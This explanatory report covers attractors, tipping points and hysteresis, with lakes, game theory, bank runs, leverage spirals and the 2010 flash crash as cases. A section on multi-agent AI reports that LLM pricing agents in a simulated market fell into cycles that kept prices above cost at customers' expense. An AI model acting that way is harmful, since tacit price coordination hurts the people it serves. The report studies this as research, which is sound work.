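# Dangerous attractor states: market crashes, arms races and AI

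## Attractors, basins and tipping points

A dangerous attractor state is a harmful condition that a system of people, institutions or machines settles into and cannot leave before much of the harm is done. It can arise without anyone choosing it. Common candidates include a market in which every sale forces another, two countries that each arm because the other does, and companies that each hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for fear that a rival will build it first. Whether any of these is an attractor depends on how it works. The terms used to decide this come from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how quantities change over time.

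A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change. Its state is the values of all the quantities at one moment. The rule usually also contains parameters, which are conditions that stay fixed or change much more slowly than the state. In a model of a lake, the state might be how murky the water is, and the parameter might be how much fertiliser washes in from nearby fields. The division is partly the modeller's choice, since the amount of fertiliser also changes over decades.

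An attractor is a state, or a recurring pattern of states, that a system returns to from all nearby starting points. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at an attractor because it rolls back after a push. A pencil balanced on its tip is also at rest, but it is not at an attractor, since the slightest touch makes it fall. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. For the marble, this is the inside of the bowl.

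Feedback creates attractors. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a rumour about a bank leads to withdrawals and the withdrawals make the rumour more believable. In balancing feedback, a change causes a response that reduces it, as with a thermostat.

### One equation with two resting states

A single short equation contains most of what matters here:

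dx/dt = x − x³ + c

The state is one number, x. The left-hand side is its rate of change, so x rises when the right-hand side is positive and falls when it is negative. The parameter c is a steady push from outside the system, which we set to zero for now.

The term x is a reinforcing feedback, which pushes x away from zero faster the further it is from zero. The term −x³ is a balancing feedback, negligible when x is small and dominant when x is large. At x = 0.1 the two terms add up to 0.099, so x climbs. At x = 2 they add up to −6, so x drops fast. Without the cubic term, x would grow forever and there would be no attractor. The two terms cancel at −1, 0 and 1. These are the fixed points, where x stays put if nothing disturbs it.

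A small change in x shows which of these points are stable. From 1.1, x falls back towards 1, and from 0.9 it rises back, so 1 is an attractor. By symmetry, so is −1. Zero is unstable, like the balanced pencil. It divides the two basins, because every negative starting value leads to −1 and every positive one to 1.

The state x can be pictured as a ball moving through thick syrup on a landscape whose height is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − cx. It moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope and never builds up momentum. When c is zero, the landscape has two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0 that stands 1/4 above the valley floors.

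A single quantity that follows a fixed rule of this kind can only settle at a fixed value or grow or fall without limit. With more quantities, an attractor can also be a repeating cycle. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) describes a model of predators and prey in which both populations hold steady until one parameter passes about 0.398. The populations then rise and fall in a cycle. Past about 0.423 the cycle disappears and the predators die out, in some cases along with the prey. With three or more quantities, an attractor can also be chaotic, which means the system never settles or repeats itself but stays within a bounded region. Two almost identical starting points on such an attractor soon lead to quite different paths. The paper's example of a chaotic attractor comes from a simplified model of the winds at middle latitudes.

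So a system can keep changing while it stays in a harmful attractor. If booms and busts formed a cycle of this type, the whole cycle would be the attractor, and a quiet year within it would not be evidence that the system had escaped.

### Why reversing the cause may not reverse the effect

Now suppose x starts at −1 and c rises slowly, tilting the landscape. At c = 0.3, the lower valley has moved up to about −0.79 and the ridge has moved down to about −0.34. At c ≈ 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), the valley and ridge merge at about −0.577 and both vanish. Only one attractor remains, at about 1.15, and x moves there. A tipping point is the value of a parameter, or the size of a shock, beyond which the system moves to another attractor.

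If somebody notices the shift and brings c back to 0.38, x stays in the upper valley. Even if c returns to its starting value of zero, x settles at 1 instead of −1. Only when c falls below about −0.385 does the upper valley disappear and x drop back to the lower state. Undoing the cause of a shift does not undo the shift, a property called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, one cannot tell which state x is in from the value of c alone, without knowing the system's history.

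The usual physical example is a shallow lake. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) describe how a clear lake with a bed of water plants can take in more and more nutrients with little visible change, then suddenly turn murky. The plants keep the water clear by holding down the sediment, taking up nutrients and sheltering the water fleas that graze on algae, and the clear water lets through the light the plants need. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the mud in search of food, and too little light reaches the bottom for plants to return.

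*Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* simulates a lake that can be either clear or turbid at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. Once the load reaches the upper limit and the water turns turbid, it must fall to about a third of that limit before the water clears. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to have followed this pattern. It lost its vegetation in the late 1960s and early 1970s and regained it only in the 1990s, when phosphorus levels were much lower than they had been at the collapse.

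Reinforcing feedback can create two attractors only if it is strong enough. In the minimal lake model given by Scheffer and his co-authors, murkiness x follows the rule dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x). The inflow of nutrients is a, the rate at which the lake loses them is b, and the extra amount that a murky lake recycles internally is r·f(x), where f rises steeply around some threshold. Two attractors can exist only if, for some x, recycling increases faster with x than loss does, meaning that r·f′(x) exceeds b. If the feedback is weaker, the lake responds more sharply to pollution than it would without feedback, but its murkiness follows the same curve whether pollution is rising or falling.

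A sudden change is therefore poor evidence of a second attractor, and a hypothesized feedback loop is not much better. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the strongest cases combine repeated shifts, separate study of the feedbacks and a model that reproduces the field data.

The evidence that shallow lakes have two alternative stable states is disputed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, collected records from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two states to learn what pattern each would produce in the data. If two states exist, averaging over several years should smooth out the effects of weather and leave the lakes in two separate groups. Instead, averaging brought the real lakes closer to a single line relating nutrients to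 algal pigment. Nutrients explained about 71 per cent of the variation in pigment in single years and about 84 per cent in five-year averages. Only 99 of the lakes had enough records for the five-year averages, and a pattern across many lakes cannot rule out two states in a particular lake, including Veluwe. Still, the results seriously weaken the common assumption that a murky lake is stuck in that state. Shallow lakes remain the textbook example, and the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* calls them canonical.

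### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) classifies tipping by its cause. In the most familiar case, described above, a parameter crosses a threshold and the attractor disappears.

A system can take some time to shift after crossing the threshold, and the shift can still be reversed during that time. If x starts at −1 and c jumps from 0 to 0.4, just past the threshold, the lower valley disappears. But the ground where it used to be is almost flat, so x takes about 17 units of time to reach zero, whereas it ordinarily recovers from a small push within a unit or two. If c returns to 0 before x reaches zero, x slides back to −1. The time available to reverse the shift is longest when the overshoot is small.

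A shock can also carry the system over the ridge without any change in the parameter. With c at zero, the system returns to the lower state after a push of 0.9 but crosses the ridge after a push of 1.1. At c = 0.3, a push of 0.45 is enough. Slow change therefore tends to make the system vulnerable to collapse, but the conspicuous event that triggers the collapse gets the blame. Scheffer and his co-authors give the example of Lake Apopka in Florida, where changes in the surrounding farmland had made the lake vulnerable for years before a hurricane tore out the water plants in 1947. Shocks can also help a system recover. Temporarily removing a large part of the fish can bring a murky lake back to a lasting clear state if the nutrient level is not too high.

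The third way to tip is for conditions to change faster than the system can follow, which can happen without a shock or the loss of an attractor. In the worked equation, moving c between its two thresholds cannot cause this, however fast c moves. The lower valley stays below −0.577 and the ridge stays above it, so the ridge never passes an x that starts in the lower valley. Tipping can occur if the entire landscape, valleys and ridge together, slides to the left at a constant speed. To stay in the lower valley, x must move left too, but the steepest part of the slope between valley and ridge drives it no faster than about 0.385 per unit of time. If the landscape slides faster than that for long enough, the ridge overtakes x, which ends up in the other valley.

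A stable lower state existed at every moment of that slide. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) treats this as the difference between rate-induced and threshold tipping. In practice, someone who checks only whether conditions are within safe limits will find them within those limits throughout.

### How hard an attractor is to leave

There are several ways to measure this, and they can disagree. One is the width of the basin. Morr and colleagues define the minimal critical shock as the shortest distance from the attractor to a point from which the system does not return. They also use basin stability, the probability that the system returns after a disturbance drawn at random from a plausible range. Researchers estimate it by running simulations from thousands of random starting points and counting how many end at the attractor.

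Basin stability is useful when large shocks keep coming. If the shocks are rare enough for the system to recover in between, the probability of surviving them all is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. A system with a 90 per cent chance of staying in its basin after each shock has about a 12 per cent chance of staying there through twenty. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) makes the recovery condition precise.

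A second measure is how quickly the system returns after a small push. Close to an attractor, a displacement shrinks exponentially, and the characteristic return time is how long it takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. At x = −1 and c = 0, this is half a unit of time. The return slows as the system approaches the threshold, so slow recovery can be a warning sign.

In the worked equation, the barrier for the lower state is the height of the ridge above the valley floor.

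| c | Lower state | Distance to ridge | Return time | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 | 0.00035 |

Basin stability behaves differently. If the random starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, half of them settle in the lower state at c = 0, and about 36 per cent still do just before that state vanishes and the figure drops to zero. Morr and his co-authors found the same sudden drop in their predator-prey model, but in a model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation the measure shrank continuously to zero. A large basin therefore doesn't guarantee that an attractor will last, because the system may be very close to a tipping point.

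The third measure is the expected waiting time when small random shocks never stop. Each shock alone is far too weak to cross the ridge, and an exit needs an unlikely run of them in the same direction. The standard result is Kramers' law, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its derivations. For a single quantity, with σ for the strength of the noise and ΔV for the barrier, the mean waiting time is approximately

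T ≈ 2π / √(V″(valley) · |V″(ridge)|) × exp(2ΔV / σ²)

The factor before the exponential depends on how sharply the valley and the ridge curve, and at c = 0 it is about 4.4. Most of the variation in the wait comes from the exponent. With a barrier of 1/4 and noise of 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the mean wait is about 33 units of time. Halving the noise to 0.25 raises the exponent to 8 and the mean wait to about 13,000, some 400 times as long. The height of the barrier matters just as much. At the lower noise level, raising c from 0 to 0.3 cuts the exponent from 8 to about 0.8, so a state that had looked permanent becomes easy to leave.

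The formula is exact only in the limit of weak noise, so the figure of 33 is rough, and at an exponent of 0.8 the formula should not be used at all. It also assumes that shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, whereas shocks in real markets and crises often come in clusters and are occasionally enormous. The extreme sensitivity carries over to these cases better than any particular number of years. Berglund notes that the waiting times follow a roughly exponential distribution, so the chance of an exit in the next moment does not depend on how long the system has already stayed. Even with a mean wait of 13,000, there is about one chance in twenty that the exit comes within the first 660.

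How long recovery takes also matters to people inside the system. Morr and colleagues include a measure that accounts for this, finite-time basin stability, which counts only the starting points from which the system returns to its attractor before a chosen deadline. A system that takes longer still recovers in the mathematical sense, but its time away from the attractor may already have been catastrophic.

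## What makes an attractor dangerous, and what is often mistaken for one

For a harmful state, the deadline in finite-time basin stability depends on how fast the harm builds up. An attractor is dangerous, rather than merely long-lasting, if harm builds up quickly compared with the time needed to leave it. Four questions help check a claim that an attractor is dangerous. They are a working tool and are not established in the literature.

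1. Which quantity settles?
2. What feedback holds it there?
3. Where does the boundary of the basin lie?
4. How long does leaving take, compared with how fast harm accrues?

In an imaginary country, most officials accept bribes. The quantity is the share of officials who do so. The feedback could be that a bribe-taker runs little risk when his superiors also take bribes, while an honest official loses income and misses promotions. The boundary is the share at which officials do equally well whether they are honest or take bribes. If it lies at 40 per cent, a purge that cuts the share from 90 to 60 per cent won't last, because the share will rise again. If a reform big enough to cross the boundary takes ten years, whether the attractor is dangerous depends on how much harm bribery does in that time.

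The total harm from an attractor state is roughly the harm it does per unit of time multiplied by the time needed to leave it. A state that people escape within a week can therefore be more dangerous than one that lasts thirty years. For example, a state that does 50 units of harm a day and takes a week to leave does 350 units in all, while one that does 1 unit a year and takes thirty years to leave does 30.

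A claim can fail at any of the four questions. If nobody can name the quantity, "attractor" is only a metaphor. If nothing pushes the quantity back after a disturbance, something else must explain why it persists.

### Patterns that resemble attractors

An evening-long blackout in a town is a brief disturbance. The attractor is the normal power supply, to which the town returns. The 2010 flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon, was also a brief disturbance. A disturbance can still do terrible damage, but because the system recovers by itself, the task is to prevent the shock or limit the damage while it lasts.

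A runaway has no resting level. Bacteria in fresh broth, for example, keep doubling until the food runs out. Every real runaway ends somewhere, but the end point can't be predicted from a model that contains only the growth. To call the end point an attractor, one has to identify the balancing feedback that would hold the system there.

Extinction is harder to escape than any attractor, because no population can recover from it, but it is not always an attractor itself. Ten rabbits on an empty island multiply, so their population moves away from zero. In some species, however, extinction is also an attractor, because animals in very small groups fail to find mates and any group below a certain size dwindles.

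Path dependence means that the outcome depends on what happened earlier. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending mostly on the first few draws. If a bucket of red balls is then added, nothing restores the old share, so that share was not an attractor. A system with two attractors is path-dependent too, so path dependence alone does not show that an attractor exists.

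Lock-in means that an outcome lasts for a very long time because nobody can change it any more. A charitable trust can be locked in this way if its founder is dead and nobody has the power to amend its deed. The trustees might all prefer to spend the money differently, but they keep to the founder's wishes because they have no way to depart from them, not because any feedback pulls them back. Arguments about the lock-in of a whole civilisation apply the same idea.

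The Nash equilibrium is the easiest of these to confuse with an attractor. It is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own. If exactly half the drivers in a country keep left and half keep right, nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a few more drivers keep left, the left becomes slightly safer, and others switch until everyone drives there. The even split is therefore an unstable equilibrium, like the pencil on its tip.

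The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't include a rule for how players change their choices. In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that what an equilibrium explains depends on the underlying dynamics. He notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, described their theory as static. It covers which equilibria exist, but not how players reach them.

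### Two games and what they imply for a remedy

Two standard games show how much the dynamics matter. In both, two players each choose to hold back or race ahead. The table gives one player's payoff.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 2 | 4 |
| Restraint | Racing | −1 | 0 |
| Racing | Restraint | 3 | 3 |
| Racing | Racing | 0 | 3 |

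In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other player does. Both therefore race and get 0, although both would have got 2 if they had held back. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the game as a prototype of the social contract. In this game, each player does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back.

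Now suppose that a large population plays one of these games in random pairs, and that each strategy spreads in proportion to its success. Let p be the share of the population that practises restraint. The usual rule, known as the replicator equation, is

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (average payoff of restraint − average payoff of racing)

In the stag hunt, restraint earns 4p on average and racing always earns 3, so the rule becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 3). Restraint therefore spreads only if more than 75 per cent of the population already practise it. At p = 0.8 it earns 3.2 and spreads, while at p = 0.7 it earns 2.8 and declines. At exactly 75 per cent, both strategies earn 3 and nobody gains by switching, so this mixture is a Nash equilibrium, as are universal restraint and universal racing. Only the two uniform states are attractors, and the mixture is the boundary between their basins.

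In the prisoner's dilemma, when a share p of the population practises restraint, restraint earns 3p − 1 and racing earns 3p. The difference is always −1, so dp/dt = −p(1 − p), and racing spreads in any mixed population. Even if 99 per cent begin with restraint, that share falls to 1 per cent in about 9 units of time. Universal restraint is a fixed point because there is no racer to imitate, but a single racer is enough to start the decline.

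A temporary push can solve a stag hunt if it lifts the share of the population holding back above a boundary, which equals the payoff of racing divided by the payoff of joint restraint. If those payoffs are 3 and 4, the boundary is 75 per cent. A subsidy that lifts the share from 60 to 80 per cent can then lapse, because restraint sustains itself, but a larger campaign that lifts it from 20 to 70 per cent has no lasting effect. Raising the payoff of joint restraint from 4 to 6 would also help, by lowering the boundary to 50 per cent.

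A temporary push can't solve a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. A penalty on racing works if it is larger than 1, but it has to stay in force, because racing spreads again once the penalty is removed. Repeated play offers another solution. Suppose two players meet for four rounds on average, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. Some players hold back in the first round and then copy the other player's last move, while the rest always race. Two copiers earn an average of 8 each over the whole encounter. When a copier meets a racer, the copier loses 1 and the racer gains 3. Copying therefore spreads once more than one in six players do it. Repetition gives the prisoner's dilemma the two basins of a stag hunt, so a temporary push can work if it raises the share of copiers above one in six.

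Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, or the reverse, leads to the wrong policy. Reassurance and summits do little in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back still gains by racing. In a stag hunt, permanent enforcement is unnecessary because cooperation, once established, lasts without it.

With two strategies, the boundary stays at 75 per cent under any learning rule that makes the strategy with the higher payoff more common, but with more strategies it depends on how people learn. According to *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, a basin can in extreme cases be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another. Answering the third of the four questions therefore requires knowing both the incentives and how people revise their choices.

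### From equilibria to dynamics among AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also shifts the focus from equilibria to dynamics, in this case for AI agents, programs that act with some autonomy. It treats a group of such agents as a dynamical system, in which settling into an equilibrium is only one of the things the group might do. If the agents do not learn, their strategies are fixed, and the state consists of their actions and surroundings. If they do learn, their strategies become part of the state, and settings such as the speed of learning become parameters.

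They list feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions among the possible problems. In this report's terms, a feedback loop is a mechanism that may produce a disturbance, a runaway or an attractor. Fast agents make such loops more dangerous because people have less time to step in. Cycles and chaos are patterns that can themselves be attractors. A phase transition happens when a system crosses a tipping point, for example when a small change in how much the agents experiment creates or destroys equilibria.

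Their example of a cycle uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning from trial and error what each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner is certain to find the best policy. Several Q-learners with partly conflicting aims can instead keep changing their strategies in a repeating cycle. The same can happen to automated bidders in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists favour that design because honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy, but the programs may never settle on honest bids.

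Researchers have since found cycles among large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let LLMs set prices in a simulated market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. In theory, prices near cost and prices near the monopoly level can both persist in such a market, but the theory does not predict which a given pair of sellers will reach. In some pairings, one LLM posted a high price and the other learned to price just below it. The first then either cut its price briefly to win customers or reset it to the maximum, and the pattern repeated. Prices kept changing but stayed above cost, at the customers' expense.

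There is also evidence that conversations between models settle into particular states. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 conversations between two models ended in repetition within 25 turns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic region of style and content, whatever the topic, and these regions were distinct for different models. They call these regions "attractor-like", which is suitably cautious because reaching the same region from similar openings is weaker evidence of an attractor than returning to it after being pushed away.

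Switching a population from one convention to another can be much easier than switching it back. *Indirect tipping* (2026) estimates how large a committed group must be to overturn a convention in a large population of LLM agents. For one pair of conventions tested with DeepSeek, 3 per cent of the population is enough in one direction, but the reverse change takes more than 63 per cent.

Hammond et al. wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had observed chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the day. At the end of that year, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) still described chaotic markets of AI agents as a scenario rather than something observed.

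The nearest finding since then comes from Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. They had committees of five LLM agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds and choose among three options. They removed all randomness, so a committee given the same text twice produced exactly the same discussion. When they made harmless changes to the wording or formatting, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Letting the agents see fewer of the earlier arguments slowed the drift in all four scenarios where they tried it, which suggests that reusing arguments is one source of the amplification.

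This is sensitivity to small differences, which alone does not make a system chaotic. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, starting points of 0.01 and −0.01 also move apart exponentially at first, but they settle at 1 and −1, and the system is not chaotic. Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish a committee that starts near the boundary between two stable outcomes from one that moves on a chaotic attractor, and Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos.

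A follow-up fits the picture of a ridge. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly changed a model's internal state while it was choosing its next word or word fragment. The text changed course within ten steps in about 12 per cent of trials when the two leading candidates were close, but in none of 2,560 trials when one was far ahead. The researchers followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end, and three reached a different decision.

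Other studies found order at a larger scale. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that discussions settled within the range of the agents' underlying beliefs. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that single conversations varied widely while the aggregate followed a regular pattern. The standard measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. The review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that nobody has measured it for language models. The 2025 statement therefore still holds, although committees of AI agents are clearly less predictable than exact repeatability would suggest. The controlled version of that result comes from a small open model.

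### Objections to attractors in societies

Some people doubt that the mathematics used to describe lakes carries over to societies, because people, unlike lakes, often respond to a forecast by inventing something new.

One reason to doubt a claimed attractor is that the variables themselves can change. A model of public opinion built around newspaper readership stops making sense once people read the news on their phones. Sometimes the changing thing can be added to the state, as Hammond and colleagues do with strategies. Otherwise the claim needs a time limit. An attractor can describe a system well for decades if disturbances die out within weeks and institutions change over decades, but not if both happen at the same pace. Many claims about markets and crises can be defended this way, but it does little to support claims about centuries.

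Unlike a marble, people also foresee what is coming and react to it. Foresight does not always help, since a depositor who sees a bank run coming withdraws first and so speeds it up. In the stag hunt, a player who expects only 70 per cent of the others to hold back will race at once. Expectations help determine how the system changes, and they can strengthen the feedback as easily as weaken it. The pricing agents studied by Bichler and colleagues sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they predicted that it would lower the rival's future prices, but they still fell into recurring patterns.

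The objection does apply where people can act together. The replicator equation assumes that players switch a few at a time, so a population in which everyone races is stuck. If the players can talk and trust one another, they can all move to restraint on the same day and cross the ridge between the two states. An agreement may therefore end a state that no individual could end alone. The answer to the fourth question should include how quickly the participants could reach one.

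The third complaint is that the label fits any outcome, since a society that stays the same can be said to be in an attractor and one that changes can be said to have passed a tipping point. Used this way, the idea explains nothing, so anyone who claims an attractor should commit to a prediction beforehand. Such a claim implies that the effects of small pushes fade, that the effects of pushes past a stated boundary do not, and that undoing the cause may not undo the shift. Experiments with people have tested predictions of this kind. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites 2021 work by Andreoni and colleagues, who showed that measurable features of a group predict where its tipping point lies. Predictions can also fail. The Danish and American lake records did not show the two separate groups of lakes that had been predicted.

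Before running the experiments in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published a prediction that a population of 20 AI agents would respond smoothly as he varied two competing incentives. The prediction couldn't be tested because the agents clustered too tightly in all 72 runs for it to apply. The population jumped from one incentive's target to the other's, and near the switching point identical conditions led to different outcomes. This looks like two attractors, but Qian arrived at that description after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

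Historical events seldom repeat under the same conditions, so the evidence about a single crash or war has to come mainly from the mechanism. This means checking whether the proposed feedback operated and whether it was strong enough to hold the system where it was.

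## How selling feeds on itself in a market crash

Mechanisms are easier to check in finance than in most fields, because trades leave records and contracts often specify when somebody must sell. The simplest case is the bank run. A bank lends for years but lets its depositors withdraw on any day, so it cannot repay them all at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement has two Nash equilibria. In one, only the people who need cash withdraw. In the other, everyone withdraws because they expect everyone else to.

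*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that return 2 per unit after two periods, but only 1 if it liquidates them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank must liquidate 32 units. The other 68 grow to 136, and each of the 75 remaining depositors gets 1.81. Cautious people prefer this to investing alone because it insures them against needing cash early.

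The patient depositors have to guess how many others will withdraw. If they expect 50 withdrawals, they wait, because waiting will bring them 1.44 and withdrawing now would bring 1.28. If they expect 60, waiting will bring only 1.16, so they do better to withdraw. With 79 withdrawals, the bank has nothing left for those who wait. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once they expect more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw. Diamond describes the calm forecast and the panicked one as locally stable, since a small change in either doesn't change what depositors do. For a run to start, the share they expect to withdraw has to rise from 25 per cent to above 56.25 per cent, which takes a signal that nearly everyone sees and believes that others see. A newspaper story can be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they expect others to act on it.

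The run soon ends. About 78 people get their 1.28, the rest get nothing, and the bank fails. The lasting damage is to borrowers whose loans the bank has called in and whose projects have stopped halfway. Diamond and Dybvig inferred that bank runs directly caused much of the economic damage of the Great Depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who had documented those runs, thought the damage came through the money supply.

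In an older account, which Diamond and Dybvig attribute to Irving Fisher, depositors run because the bank's assets have already lost so much value that they no longer cover the deposits. In that case there is no calm state to return to, and reassurance only changes who gets paid before the bank fails.

Where the panic really is self-fulfilling, an announcement can be enough to prevent it. Suppose the bank says it will stop paying out after 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors then know that 68 units will stay invested and that they will get 1.81 whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run. This works only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If that number varies, government deposit insurance works better, because it removes the panicked equilibrium without cutting off people in need. Deposits above the insured limit remain exposed, and they made up most of the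 deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a run in March 2023.

### Forced sales

In a securities market, borrowing can force investors to sell assets, as withdrawals can force a bank to. Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100 and owes 90. Its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, is 10, and its leverage, assets divided by equity, is also 10. The lender will not allow more leverage than that.

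Now the price falls by 1 per cent. The assets are worth 99, the debt is still 90, and equity has dropped to 9. At tenfold leverage, equity of 9 supports only 90 of assets, so the fund has to sell about 9 and repay debt with the proceeds.

If buyers take the 9 at the current price, the matter ends there. Suppose instead that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05 per cent. The sale of 9 then takes another 0.45 per cent off the price. This forces a further sale, which takes off about 0.2 per cent, and so on. To first order, each fall is 0.45 times the one before, and the total comes to about 1.8 per cent:

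total fall = initial fall / (1 − (leverage − 1) × price impact)

Price impact here means the percentage fall in price when the fund sells 1 per cent of its original holdings. The threshold is (leverage − 1) × price impact = 1. At that point, each fall causes another just as large, so the series of falls no longer converges. For this fund, the threshold is a price impact of about 0.11 per cent. With threefold leverage, it would be 0.5 per cent.

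Even past the threshold, the price stops falling before it reaches zero, because the fund has less to sell after each round. The formula ignores this. A round-by-round calculation at the threshold shows the price falling by about 5 per cent in total and the fund selling more than a third of its holdings. At an impact of 0.3 per cent per unit, the third round of sales makes the fund insolvent. The selling stops when the sellers run out of assets, fail, or find buyers who do not depend on loans. The loop can therefore explain how a price falls a long way, but not why it stays down.

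The threshold also applies to a group of funds that own the same asset. If ten funds like this one sell at once, the product is 4.5 instead of 0.45, even though each fund might have tested its own sales and found them well below the threshold.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, call this the loss spiral and link it to a second loop, the margin spiral. A margin is the part of an asset's price that traders must pay with their own money, 10 per cent in the example. Lenders may raise the margin when trading thins and prices become volatile. If the lender raises it to 15 per cent after the first fall, the fund's equity of 9 supports only 60 of assets, so it must sell 39 instead of 9. In October 1987, when share prices collapsed around the world, the margin on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

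Lenders do not always raise margins when prices fall. If they know that a price is low only because buyers have yet to arrive, they can safely lower margins, because the low price protects them against further losses. They raise margins when they cannot tell whether the price fell because of a shortage of buyers or because of bad news about the asset. The same fall in price can therefore die out or spread, depending on what lenders know.

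With both loops, a market can have two equilibria. In the liquid one, low margins let traders buy whenever others need to sell, and their buying keeps margins low. In the illiquid one, high margins keep traders out, and their absence keeps margins high. Only the liquid equilibrium exists when traders have plenty of capital, only the illiquid one when they have very little, and both are possible over a range in between. This resembles the tilting landscape of dx/dt = x − x³ + c, with traders' capital in place of c. When capital is just above the level at which the liquid equilibrium disappears, a small loss can make the market suddenly illiquid. Illiquidity also spreads to assets that have had no bad news, because traders who are short of capital cut back everywhere, and most of all in risky assets with high margins.

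Brunnermeier and Pedersen give the crisis of 2007–08 as an example. Losses on risky US mortgages were several hundred billion dollars, about 5 per cent of the value of the stock market. By the time they wrote, the stock market had lost more than $8 trillion. Spirals may not account for the whole difference, since share prices also fall when investors expect a recession. The rise in margins is more specific evidence of spirals, because the model predicts it, whereas expected profits can fall without margins rising.

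### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash was recorded in much finer detail. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as fast.

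*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This created its own loop, because heavier trading by alarmed investors made the program sell faster.

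Buyers took the contracts at first. Some were arbitrageurs, who passed the pressure on to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 were left, under 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. The price impact of a sale had been small in the morning but was now very large. The formula for forced sales shows why that matters even if nobody's leverage has changed.

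At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard paused trading when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens the day. The price stabilised, then climbed, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

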